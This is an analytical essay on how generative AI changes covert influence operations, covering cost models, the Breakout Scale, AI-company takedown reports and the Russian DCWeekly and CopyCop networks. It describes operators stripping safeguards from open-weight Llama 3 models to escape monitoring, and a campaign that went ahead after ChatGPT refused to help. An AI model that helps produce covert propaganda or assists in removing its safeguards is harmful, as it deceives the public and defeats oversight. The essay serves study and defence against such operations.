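# Which actors gain most from generative AI in influence operations

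## What an influence operation is and how uplift can be measured

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The hidden party may be an intelligence service, a company with a paying client, an exiled opposition movement or one person. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the practice by its covert or deceptive method, so the message may be true and the sender may be anyone. An accurate article can therefore be part of an influence operation if a government wrote it and published it under the name of an invented local journalist. Some operations try to persuade people. Others try to stir up those who already agree, or to draw attention away from an awkward story by flooding the discussion with other material, which can work even if nobody believes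 that material.

Influence operations long predate generative AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States had made HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, provoked a protest and a counter-protest outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. By the time Goldstein and colleagues wrote, Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries, many of which targeted the operators' fellow citizens.

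Influence operations already had offices, budgets and established practices when generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, became available. Goldstein and colleagues expected the models to bring in new propagandists and to favour firms for hire. Finding out who has gained most requires describing the work an operation involves and defining what counts as a gain.

### The steps of an operation

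Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divide all kinds of online operations, from espionage to romance scams, into ten links. The chain begins with acquiring and disguising accounts and other assets, continues through planning, evading detection and engaging with targets, and ends with surviving removal. Few operations go through all ten. Writing content is not one of the links, but the framework is meant to help investigators disrupt operations, so the omission does not prove that writing was ever cheap. A division into seven steps is more useful for assessing language models.

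Planning means choosing a target, an audience and a line of attack. The Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how much response they drew. The next step is to write the content and often to translate it. In 2020 the same organisation ran a sham news site called PeaceData. It copied articles from real outlets and recruited freelancers through job forums, paying them by PayPal. A language model can do the writing those freelancers did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who prompted in Russian and received text in Argentinian Spanish. It is a takedown report, which is a company's published account of operations it found and removed from its service.

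Making pictures and video is a third step. Operators used to steal profile photographs or take synthetic faces from free websites. More recently, an exile network described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) animated invented Iranians and gave them Persian voices.

Each fake account usually needs an email address or phone number, and an IP address that does not reveal who runs the account. Operations register accounts in bulk or buy them. In a guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), the analyst Jacob Wallis recalls studying 940 Twitter accounts from a Chinese government campaign. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support before they all switched at once to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis's team took this as a sign that a proxy had bought them on the market. A language model cannot issue SIM cards for registering accounts,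 but it can write software that makes a thousand fake accounts look active.

Distribution means putting content in front of people outside the operation. Nimmo and Hutchins distinguish "post and pray", in which the operator makes no visible effort to find an audience, from targeted engagement, such as buying ads, replying to chosen people or sending articles to real editors. Winning trust takes longer, because a persona, meaning an invented identity that runs an account or signs articles, needs a history, matching profiles on several sites and, ideally, a real outlet willing to publish its articles.

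Once an operation has more than one member, somebody also has to manage staff and report to whoever funds it. OpenAI found a user in Pakistan asking for help with instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Anthropic found operators drafting employment contracts and rubrics for scoring their writers.

A bottleneck is a step that limits the result of the whole operation. If an operation already has more articles than readers, more articles will change little, even if a model makes them cheap to produce.

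### Uplift as a difference

Marginal uplift is what an actor achieves with a generative model minus what it would have achieved with its next best means, which might be freelancers, a translation bureau, copied articles or, for some actors, nothing. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to influence, defining it as the difference between how a population behaves after an intervention and how it would probably have behaved without it. The paper treats views, shares and the recurrence of a narrative as intermediate measures, because a person can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, and believe it without acting on it.

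Let B0 be how the public behaves with no operation, B1 how it behaves when the actor runs the operation without a generative model, and B2 how it behaves when the actor runs it with one. The operation's effect is B2 − B0, and the effect it would have had without the model is B1 − B0. Uplift is the difference between these, B2 − B1. For a newcomer who could not have run an operation without the model, B1 equals B0, so the whole effect counts as uplift. Observers see only B2, so to estimate B1 they need either the same actor's record from before it adopted the model or the record of a comparable actor that did not use one.

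It is hard to detect an influence operation's effect at all, let alone how much AI adds to it. Goldstein and colleagues cite a comparison of Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts and users who had not, which found no substantial effects on their political attitudes in late 2017. For open campaigning, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had close to zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Neither result shows that influence is impossible, but the difference between two effects that may both be tiny is very hard to detect. Most evidence on uplift therefore concerns output and reach (the number of real people outside the operation who see its content).

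Gains can also be measured in relative or absolute terms. Relative gain is a multiple of what the actor could do before, and absolute gain is the added effect on the public. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model lets a state newsroom go from publishing 1,000 items a month and reaching 2 million people to publishing 1,200 and reaching 2.1 million. Suppose it also lets a lone operator go from 20 items and 1,000 readers to 400 items and 10,000 readers. The operator's output has grown twentyfold and its audience tenfold, while the newsroom's have grown by 20% and 5%. But the newsroom has gained 100,000 readers and the operator only 9,000. If one in every thousand new readers changes some behaviour, the newsroom has influenced 100 more people and the operator 9. The operator would have the larger absolute gain only if its new readers were more than eleven times as likely to change their behaviour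 as the newsroom's.

Ranking actors by the multiple of their starting capacity tends to favour those who started with least, while ranking them by absolute effect tends to favour those who already have an audience. The multiple is undefined for new entrants because their starting capacity is zero. Economists would call entry a gain at the extensive margin and an improvement to an existing operation a gain at the intensive margin. Some intensive gains don't affect the public. If an office produces the same propaganda with half the staff, the money it saves matters to others only if the office spends it on more or better propaganda.

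In September 2026 Anthropic described uplift using the same counterfactual, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Its investigators assess the difference by speed, scale and depth, terms they introduce in discussing hacking. For influence operations, speed would be the time from a news event to a finished post, scale would be the number of posts, languages or accounts, and depth would presumably be how closely the material fits a particular audience or person. All three describe what the actor can do, so they are closer to measures of relative gain than to measures of effect on the public. Anthropic rates the impact of influence operations separately, on the Breakout Scale.

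### States, firms, small groups and individuals

States run influence operations through intelligence services, police forces, ministries and state media. Influence-for-hire firms run them for clients, sometimes alongside ordinary advertising work. Small groups, such as parties, exile movements and activist networks, pursue their own causes with limited staff. Individuals use whatever tools they can rent.

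Contractors and proxies make these classes hard to separate. States use their own employees or outsource to what Goldstein and colleagues call "digital mercenaries". Anthropic traced about 70 sham news sites to a French advertising agency but could not establish which customers had commissioned the work. OpenAI's Argentinian case involved both a for-hire actor in Pakistan and Russian-speaking users elsewhere. An account run by one person can also look independent but have ties to a state. Anthropic removed two such accounts and linked one operator to the Russian state and the other to the Emirati government.

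A workable rule is to class an operation by whoever sets its aims and pays for it, or by whoever does the work if the sponsor is unknown. The choice affects which gains are counted, because a hired firm may keep what it saves on labour as profit, while its client gets plausible deniability and a capability it could not or would not build itself.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, devised the Breakout Scale to let researchers compare operations that are still running. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* introduced it in 2020. The scale sorts operations by whether their content crosses from one platform to others and whether it spreads from one community to many. A community here is a group of like-minded people who draw on a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local newspaper. The examples in the table come from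 Nimmo's later essay in the guide by Jackson and colleagues.

| Category | How far the content has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without breaking out of the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
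| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in places from Hong Kong to Venezuela picked up its content in late 2020 |
| 4 | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Internet Research Agency tweets |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
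| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

A rating applies to a campaign at one point in time, so a long campaign may receive many. Spamouflage spent most of its time at Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

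Nimmo claims to measure only "potential impact". An operation must be seen to succeed, but many people can see it without changing their minds. Brookings says an advantage of Nimmo's scale is that analysts need not measure changes in the targets' behaviour. This makes the scale quick to use, but it leaves out the behaviour change that Langlois-Berthelot and Janin insist on measuring.

The scale cannot measure uplift either, because a rating doesn't account for what the actor could do before. Secondary Infektion and Spamouflage both reached Category Five by 2022, before the current generation of language models, and in each case it was because a politician amplified the operation's content. An operation that uses AI and is rated Category Four might have received the same rating without it. Subtracting one rating from another doesn't work, because the categories are not equal in size. A partisan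 Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One, while forgeries that hardly anyone opened count as Category Two.

Media ownership also makes the score harder to interpret. Anthropic gave a Four to a Russian operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a Two to an exile network with its own satellite television and shortwave radio. The gap may exist because local news outlets also carried the Russian material, but both actors could already broadcast before they used a language model.

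*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the further objection that the scale, which suits operations that seek to go viral, falls short for those that work by building relationships or becoming part of a community. Goldstein and colleagues mention Iranian agents who infiltrated small Israeli WhatsApp groups. Those agents could achieve all their goals and still score very low on the scale.

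### The limits of takedown reports

Much of the public evidence on how operators use generative models comes from takedown reports, whose gaps affect any ranking of actors. An AI laboratory sees only the traffic to its own models, and OpenAI notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, but the same user later returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead by other means. Because the refusal involved only one product, it is very little evidence of how much generative models as a class help the actor. Anthropic cannot see an operation once it goes live and relies on outside research for what happened next.

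Companies can report only the operations they detect, and they probably detect careless operators more often. The Iranian operators in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with the model. Anthropic describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" it has found rather than typical misuse, so its nine influence cases don't show how common firms are relative to states. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so a low Breakout rating for one of these partly reflects how quickly it was banned.

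Operators' own figures deserve suspicion. Goldstein and colleagues note from the historical literature that intelligence agencies have long inflated the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain. In 2018, after losing about a hundred Instagram accounts, the Internet Research Agency falsely claimed that it had already decided the outcome of the American midterm elections. An official who polishes a status report with a chatbot is writing for superiors who want good news, and a firm that shows customers a dashboard has a reason to exaggerate its results. Anthropic found one such dashboard that recorded millions of views and likes for a single politician's account, but could not verify the figures. The evidence is firmer when investigators match text from a model's logs, word for word, to public posts.

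Open-weight models leave the widest gap in the evidence, because anyone can download and run them without the developer seeing the use. OpenAI learned from what one user typed into ChatGPT that Chinese operators were running DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. Organisations with servers and engineers can most easily hide their work this way, so takedown reports probably understate states' use of models more than lone operators' use. This is a weak guess, because smaller open-weight models also run on a home computer.

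## Cost models: when cheaper text helps and when it does not

A language model can write a social media post for a cent or less, but how much an operator saves also depends on what human writers cost and how many of the model's drafts are fit to publish. How much that saving matters to the operation depends on the share of its budget that went to writing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the saving for short posts but did not consider the rest of the budget.

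### The price of a usable post

If an operation pays its writers w dollars an hour and each writes L posts an hour, a post costs w/L dollars. Musser took both figures mostly from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency's job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, and in 2022 a reporter who applied to a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z, got an offer worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z asked for 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency had asked the people running its Twitter accounts for only five or six tweets an hour. These figures put the cost of a post between 6 cents and $1.91. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and got an average of 44 cents.

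Now suppose the same workers check a model's drafts instead of writing. Each draft costs IC to generate (IC stands for inference cost, the price of running the model). A worker can prompt for and check α times as many drafts in an hour as he or she could write, so the labour on each draft costs w/(αL). If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the operation has to pay for 1/p drafts to get one post:

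cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Musser let α range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who used code-completion tools. He assumed that inference costs between $0.0006 and $0.024 a post. The low end reflects what OpenAI and Cohere charged in mid-2023, and the high end allows for an operator running its own hardware less efficiently. If three drafts in four are usable, averaging over these ranges gives about 13 cents a post, compared with 44 cents for a human writer.

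To find the point at which the model starts to pay, set the two costs equal and solve for p:

break-even p = 1/α + IC × L/w

The term 1/α is the time spent checking a draft divided by the time spent writing a post, and the other term is the price of inference divided by the price of a human post. Over Musser's ranges they average about 0.20 and 0.04, which gives the paper's main result that an operator breaks even if about 25% of the model's drafts are usable. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 51%. Nearly all of the spread comes from α, which Musser had to base on data from programmers because nobody had measured it for propagandists.

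Above the break-even point, the saving rises quickly. When 75% of a model's output is usable, the saving is about two thirds of the cost of content, and Musser gives a figure of 70% for a highly reliable model. Over a campaign of ten million tweets, the saving is roughly $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had more than ten million tweets in the datasets of removed accounts that Twitter published between 2018 and 2021. Some state campaigns in those datasets used heavy automation, including automatic postings from the Quran, where there were no writers to replace. A lone operator who publishes 1,000 posts a month would save about $300 a month at the same rate, so the biggest producers save the most in dollars.

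Musser found that a state would hardly ever recover the cost of training its own model to avoid monitoring by an outside company. In one scenario, an operator can spend $600 adapting an open-weight model so that 85% of its drafts are usable, or $4.6 million, an estimate of GPT-3's training cost, on a new model whose drafts are all usable. The new model saves only a penny or two per post, so the operator would have to publish about 410 million posts to recover the money. One estimate puts the Chinese government's output at 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and no single office would recoup the cost of training. The new model would also lose its advantage if someone released a better free one in the meantime, which was likely in 2023 and looks even more likely now. A small group can download the same open-weight model as a ministry, so a large budget brings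 little advantage in the text itself.

Monitoring by AI companies doesn't reduce these savings much. Musser assumed that each ban costs the operator between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or about $7. If the only alternative were human writers, a company would have to detect misuse in about 4% of drafts before the operator gave up on a model with 75% usable output. But if an open-weight model with 70% usable output is available, the operator will switch to it at a much lower detection rate. Monitoring can then add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, a quarter of the saving.

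### What has changed since 2023

The price of inference for a given quality of text has fallen steeply since Musser made these estimates, but this changes the results only modestly because inference was already a small part of the cost. If inference were free, the break-even point would fall from about 25% to 20%, and the saving when 75% of drafts are usable would rise from 67% to 73%. Models have also become more reliable, which raises p. But even with free inference and no wasted drafts, an operator who has a person check every post can save only about 80% on average over Musser's ranges, because checking takes time.

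Dropping the human check would save more, cutting the cost of a post to about a cent even at 2023 prices. Musser thought few operators would do this, because most need consistent posts of reasonable quality. The exception was campaigns of distraction, where the quality of a single post hardly matters. As models make fewer embarrassing mistakes, more campaigns should be able to drop the check.

The cost model also leaves out the quality of the text. Stilted English and text copied from account to account have often exposed operations, and a language model helps operators avoid both. An operator who used to write badly in a foreign language may therefore gain more than the estimated savings.

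Organisations also differ in how much they want to save. Musser expected firms for hire to adopt models more eagerly than scattered officials would. A firm that charges clients by the campaign has an obvious reason to cut its costs. Musser also speculated that a department whose standing depends on its headcount might not want to cut staff at all, though it isn't clear that any major propaganda office works this way.

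### How much of the budget was content

Musser notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing their content. Let c be the share of an operation's budget spent on content, and s the fraction of that cost a model saves. Work that used to cost one dollar now costs (1 − c) + c(1 − s) = 1 − cs dollars, so a fixed budget buys 1/(1 − cs) times as much as before. The values below are hypothetical.

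| Share of budget spent on content (c) | Model saves 70% of content cost | Model makes content free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 times as much | 1.25 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.54 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 0.8 | 2.27 times as much | 5 times as much |

An operator who spends a fifth of the budget on content can increase volume by at most 25 percent on the same budget, even if models make content free. This limit assumes that twice as many posts need twice as many accounts and managers, so an operator with idle accounts could exceed it.

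The Internet Research Agency has left the best record of what an operation spent before generative AI. Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017), citing the Russian business newspaper RBC, reports that the agency's American desk spent $2.3 million over two years. That included about $120,000 on promoting posts and $80,000 on American activists who did not know where the money came from. Most of the rest went on up to 90 staff, whose salaries RBC put at about $1 million a year, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). If the whole payroll counts as content, content's share of spending, c, is about 0.87, and a model that saved 70% of the payroll would let the desk do about 2.6 times as much on the same budget.

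But the payroll covered much more than writing. The agency's employees ranged from people who invented personas to technical and administrative staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. RBC also reported that in September 2016 the American desk published more than 1,000 pieces of content a week. At 1,000 a week, salaries come to about $19 per piece, more than forty times Musser's average for a post. Some pieces were presumably videos or graphics, and RBC may not have counted comments, but the gap is so large that the staff probably spent much of their time on other work. They also ran communities with more than six million subscribers and organised 40 rallies from St Petersburg. If writing cost 44 cents per piece, it took up about 2% of the desk's budget, and cheaper writing would have made almost no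 difference.

So c for the American desk could be from 0.02 to 0.87, depending on what counts as content. The low figure probably understates what a model could do for such an office, because current models can also analyse audiences, draft replies and write the software that runs accounts. For an operator today, c should include every task a model can take over.

The agency was part of a larger enterprise called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and Europeans. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, puts the project's spending in 2016 at about $12 million. In the first half of 2018, when the proposed budget was more than $10 million, the project listed about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram advertisements, and $18,000 for bloggers and for developing Twitter accounts, which together make up less than 1% of the budget.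 The complaint gives no amounts for other promotional items, but the project seems to have bought little of its American audience through advertising. Distribution may still have been expensive, because employees built the audience by running pages and groups, and the payroll covered both that work and the writing.

Firms for hire priced writing and placement separately. In 2019 the security company Recorded Future invented a business and hired one vendor from a Russian-language criminal forum to praise it and another to smear it. Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* reproduces one vendor's list of websites and newspapers that would supposedly carry an article. The cheapest placement cost $180, the most common price was $600, and the vendor asked $49,440 for the *Financial Times*. For writing, the vendors charged only $15 and $45 for an article of up to 1,000 characters, according to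 SensorsTechForum's *Disinformation-as-a-Service Now Offered on Dark Web Forums*. If the placement fee didn't already include the writing, writing made up 2% to 7% of the total price of a short article on a $600 site. A model that cut the writing cost by 70% would let a client buy at most 5% more articles for the same money.

A model would have fixed one of these vendors' English at once, but it would not have prevented the other's accounts from being banned. The vendor hired to praise the company had to rewrite its English articles several times before they could pass as the work of a native speaker. The other explained that it usually created a few thousand accounts for a campaign because only some would survive without a ban.

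### Who could enter for the first time

The budget formula also applies to newcomers. If the smallest operation worth running used to cost M, it now costs M(1 − cs), and anyone with a budget between those two amounts can afford to start. Suppose M is $1,000 a month and the model saves 70% of content costs. If content makes up 80% of the total cost, the minimum falls to $440, and a group with $500 a month can start. If content makes up only 20%, the minimum falls to $860, and the group still can't afford it.

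How many more people can run a campaign because of cheaper text depends on the previous minimum cost, which was already very low for a crude campaign. Axios' *Google sibling company Jigsaw purchased a Russian troll campaign* (2019) describes an experiment in which Jigsaw set up a website attacking Stalin and paid a Russian firm $250 to discredit it. In two weeks the firm produced 730 tweets from 25 accounts, plus 100 forum posts. That is about 30 cents a post including the accounts, which is less than Musser's average for the writing alone, though these figures don't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind about Stalin. Anyone with $250 who was willing to deal with such a firm could have bought the same campaign, at least in Russian.

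Time is a better measure than money for people who do the work themselves. Someone with ten spare hours a week who writes 15 posts an hour can produce 150. If they use a model, review drafts at the middle of Musser's range of speeds, and find three quarters of the drafts usable, they can produce 675, or 4.5 times as many. But if they previously spent half of those ten hours managing accounts and answering people, the whole operation can grow to only about 1.6 times its original size. People who can't write the target language at all gain most, because they would otherwise have to pay a translator or give up.

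Where posting is free and someone is obliged to read what arrives, one person doesn't need followers. Producing text is nearly the whole cost, so it is a real bottleneck. Goldstein and colleagues describe a medical student who answered a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019 with comments generated by GPT-2, an early language model. Volunteers later couldn't tell them from comments written by people. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. The legislators answered both kinds equally often on some topics and answered GPT-3's slightly less often on others.

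### Two rival predictions

Goldstein and colleagues expected generative models to bring in more, and more varied, propagandists. Their argument holds only if cost is what keeps people out, if content and personas are a large enough part of that cost for a model to lower the threshold noticeably, and if some people with a political motive were only just unable to afford an operation. Jigsaw's $250 campaign is evidence that cost did not keep many people out, at least from crude campaigns. As evidence that newcomers can use models, Goldstein and colleagues cite the student in Idaho and a researcher who adapted a public model and posted more than 30,000 of its messages on the forum 4chan. Both cases show that one person can do it, but they are little evidence of how many people want to, since both operators were experimenting.

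Goldstein and colleagues also predicted that firms for hire would become more important. Political actors were already outsourcing. Musser cites an estimate, drawn from public contracts, that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that firms which automate writing could gain an edge over competitors. They also reasoned that a firm with a legitimate marketing business would probably get access to a model even if AI companies kept known propagandists out, so it could act as a front for customers without access. But a model that makes writing cheap for the firm also makes it cheap for the client, who may then have less reason to hire anyone. The prediction is more plausible if clients are mainly paying for accounts that don't get taken down and for somebody else to take the blame.

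Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that cheaper production would have little effect on how much misinformation people consume. More supply would raise consumption only if misinformation were scarce or if people wanted misinformation they couldn't find, and Simon and colleagues saw no sign of either. False stories were already cheap to make, and huge numbers went unread. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation. Most of the consumption comes from a small group of very active users who seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Attention is finite, so additional posts mostly compete for the same readers.

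They gave similar answers to the claims that AI would make misinformation better written or more personal. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, and publishers of reliable news can use the new tools too. Because people see so much more reliable content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases that of reliable news to tip the balance. Personalised text still has to reach the right person, and models don't lower the cost of that. They saw the cost of reaching people, not the cost of creating content, as the bottleneck.

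This argument is strong on the total amount of misinformation that people consume but weaker on who gains. Even if attention is fixed, one operation can take readers from another without changing the total. Influence operations also use true stories, which a study of misinformation won't count. As Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge, the premise that supply is plentiful comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. It may not hold in a small language with few news sites, where a hundred new articles a day could be much of what there is to read. They also set aside chatbots that befriend people before feeding them misinformation, an idea they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

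Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, revisited the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not appear. They point out that even open campaigns struggle to persuade. Political advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during that year's American presidential election, yet an experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. This is good evidence that elections are hard to swing, but it doesn't rule out that some operators gained from AI, and it comes from a period when models were much weaker than they are now.

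Both sides expect an operation's output to rise after it adopts a model, so such a rise isn't evidence for one over the other. The prediction of more propagandists would look doubtful if, after several years of cheap models, nearly all newly discovered operations still belonged to actors who had run them before, even though investigators were looking just as hard for newcomers. The prediction about outsourcing would fail if clients took their campaigns back in-house. The strongest evidence against Simon, Altay and Mercier would be an operation that changed only how it produced its content, kept the same accounts and promotion budget, and then reached many more real people. If many new operators appeared but had almost no readers, that would support Goldstein and colleagues on entry, but Simon, Altay and Mercier expect the same result.

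## Russian newsrooms before and after adopting language models

DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, copied its articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with a language model. Researchers can therefore compare the same operation before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured how the site's output changed and whether the new articles were less convincing, but not how many people read the site.

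### The switch at DCWeekly

Most of the site's articles were filler that made it look like a genuine newsroom. The operators planted more than a dozen invented stories among them, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. The best known was that associates of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further aid, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

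Before adopting language models, the operators copied filler articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September 2023, searches for phrases from the articles found no matches, although the facts, quotations and pictures still came from stories published elsewhere that day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes from the model that revealed instructions such as favouring Republicans and being cynical about NATO. The operators also used the model to score possible source articles for importance.

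Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. This comparison excludes the two months before the switch, when output dropped sharply. Including them would have made the increase look larger.

A likely explanation for this increase is that the language model made more articles usable. DCWeekly's operators had depended on a few hyperpartisan sites that already had the right slant but published a limited number of stories. With the model, they could add the slant to a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media. Cheaper writing probably doesn't explain the increase, because Musser's cost model compares a language model with paid writers, and DCWeekly had been copying its filler for free.

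To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates what share p of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how much an article mixes topics, and it is zero for an article about only one. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when the analysis used anywhere from 4 to 48 topics. The change in sources is better evidence that the site's range grew, because a site that published one single-topic article on each of 28 topics would have an average entropy of zero. The site's emphasis also shifted between June and October. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel didn't fully explain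 the increases for guns and crime.

For the survey, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value of 0.513 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so any loss of credibility was probably small. The copied articles came from established partisan and state outlets, so an early model roughly matched the writers whose work DCWeekly had been copying.

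### The limits of a single site

Wack and colleagues had no similar site that kept copying, so they could not rule out other changes at the same time. The slump before the switch suggests the operators may already have been reorganising. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, and a major war gives any news site more to publish.

We also learn little about the invented stories from the rise in output. Wack and colleagues didn't test whether the model helped the operators produce more of these stories or reach more readers with them. Survey participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the survey doesn't show that anyone else would have. DCWeekly therefore isn't evidence against Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that distribution is the bottleneck.

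Language models may also make losing a site less damaging, if they can quickly fill a new one with plausible articles. The archive may not show this gain. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, several nearly identical sites appeared within months, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

### CopyCop and Storm-1516

DCWeekly was part of a larger effort that researchers call CopyCop or Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) treats the names as synonyms. Other investigators make a distinction that is useful here, using Storm-1516 for the operation that invents and spreads stories and CopyCop for the websites that publish them.

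John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the websites. Recorded Future (2024) described him as the reported owner of DCWeekly. Dougan has said he owned several of the sites that followed it, but denies they were part of a Russian operation. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025, and Russia awarded him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The US Treasury and *The Washington Post* have linked him to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which reportedly paid for the servers that run his language models. If it did, CopyCop counts as a state operation, although one man may do much of the work.

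By 2025 CopyCop had probably stopped relying on OpenAI. Recorded Future concluded that the network was running altered versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with the safeguards removed. The likely versions have eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles to train one. Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop sites published requests for clarification that the model had produced instead of rewritten articles. With the GRU's funding, the network seems to have escaped monitoring by an AI company, but not to have produced better text than a hobbyist could.

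Poor quality control is common elsewhere too. Graphika, a social media analysis company, studied nine operations, including Chinese and Russian ones, and found that all of them increasingly used generative AI, often badly, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

The text model mainly helped CopyCop maintain many plausible sites that could carry the few stories that mattered. Recorded Future found at least 200 new CopyCop sites between January and September 2025, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany. At least 141 posed as French news outlets. But of 35 American-themed sites registered in January, only six had published the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media by the time of the report. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. In June 2024, Recorded Future had found that the network's new AI-generated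 articles got almost no amplification, while people had probably written its targeted pieces.

### How an invented story finds readers

On 4 February 2026, a website impersonating the French outlet FranceSoir claimed that newly released emails showed President Emmanuel Macron had often visited Jeffrey Epstein's home in Paris. The article carried the name of Victor Cousin, a newspaper reporter who had not written it. According to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, the operators had earlier set up 91 fake articles under his name to make it more credible. A language model can produce 91 such articles for very little money. The story was then spread by accounts that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, believes were paid. It appeared in 38,000 posts on X and drew 20.4 million views (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026, *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts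 to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*).

Storm-1516 uses both sympathetic and paid accounts. The X account Johnny Midnight, whose owner is unknown, has posted almost 60 of its stories to more than 630,000 followers. An American influencer with more than 650,000 followers told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud (*A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, Rosales and Murphy; Odongo, 2024). His fee was more than 200 times Musser's average cost for a post by a human writer, so a model that made the text free would save almost nothing.

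*Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes how Storm-1516 also used a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa before Hungary's election in April 2026. Defense One (2026) reports that 36 such accounts had between 10,000 and 80,000 followers each and posted no Storm-1516 content before January 2026. The operation could therefore rent an audience that others had built. Several dozen of its stories targeted Hungary, and many of them attacked the opposition leader Péter Magyar. He won, though that doesn't prove the stories had no effect.

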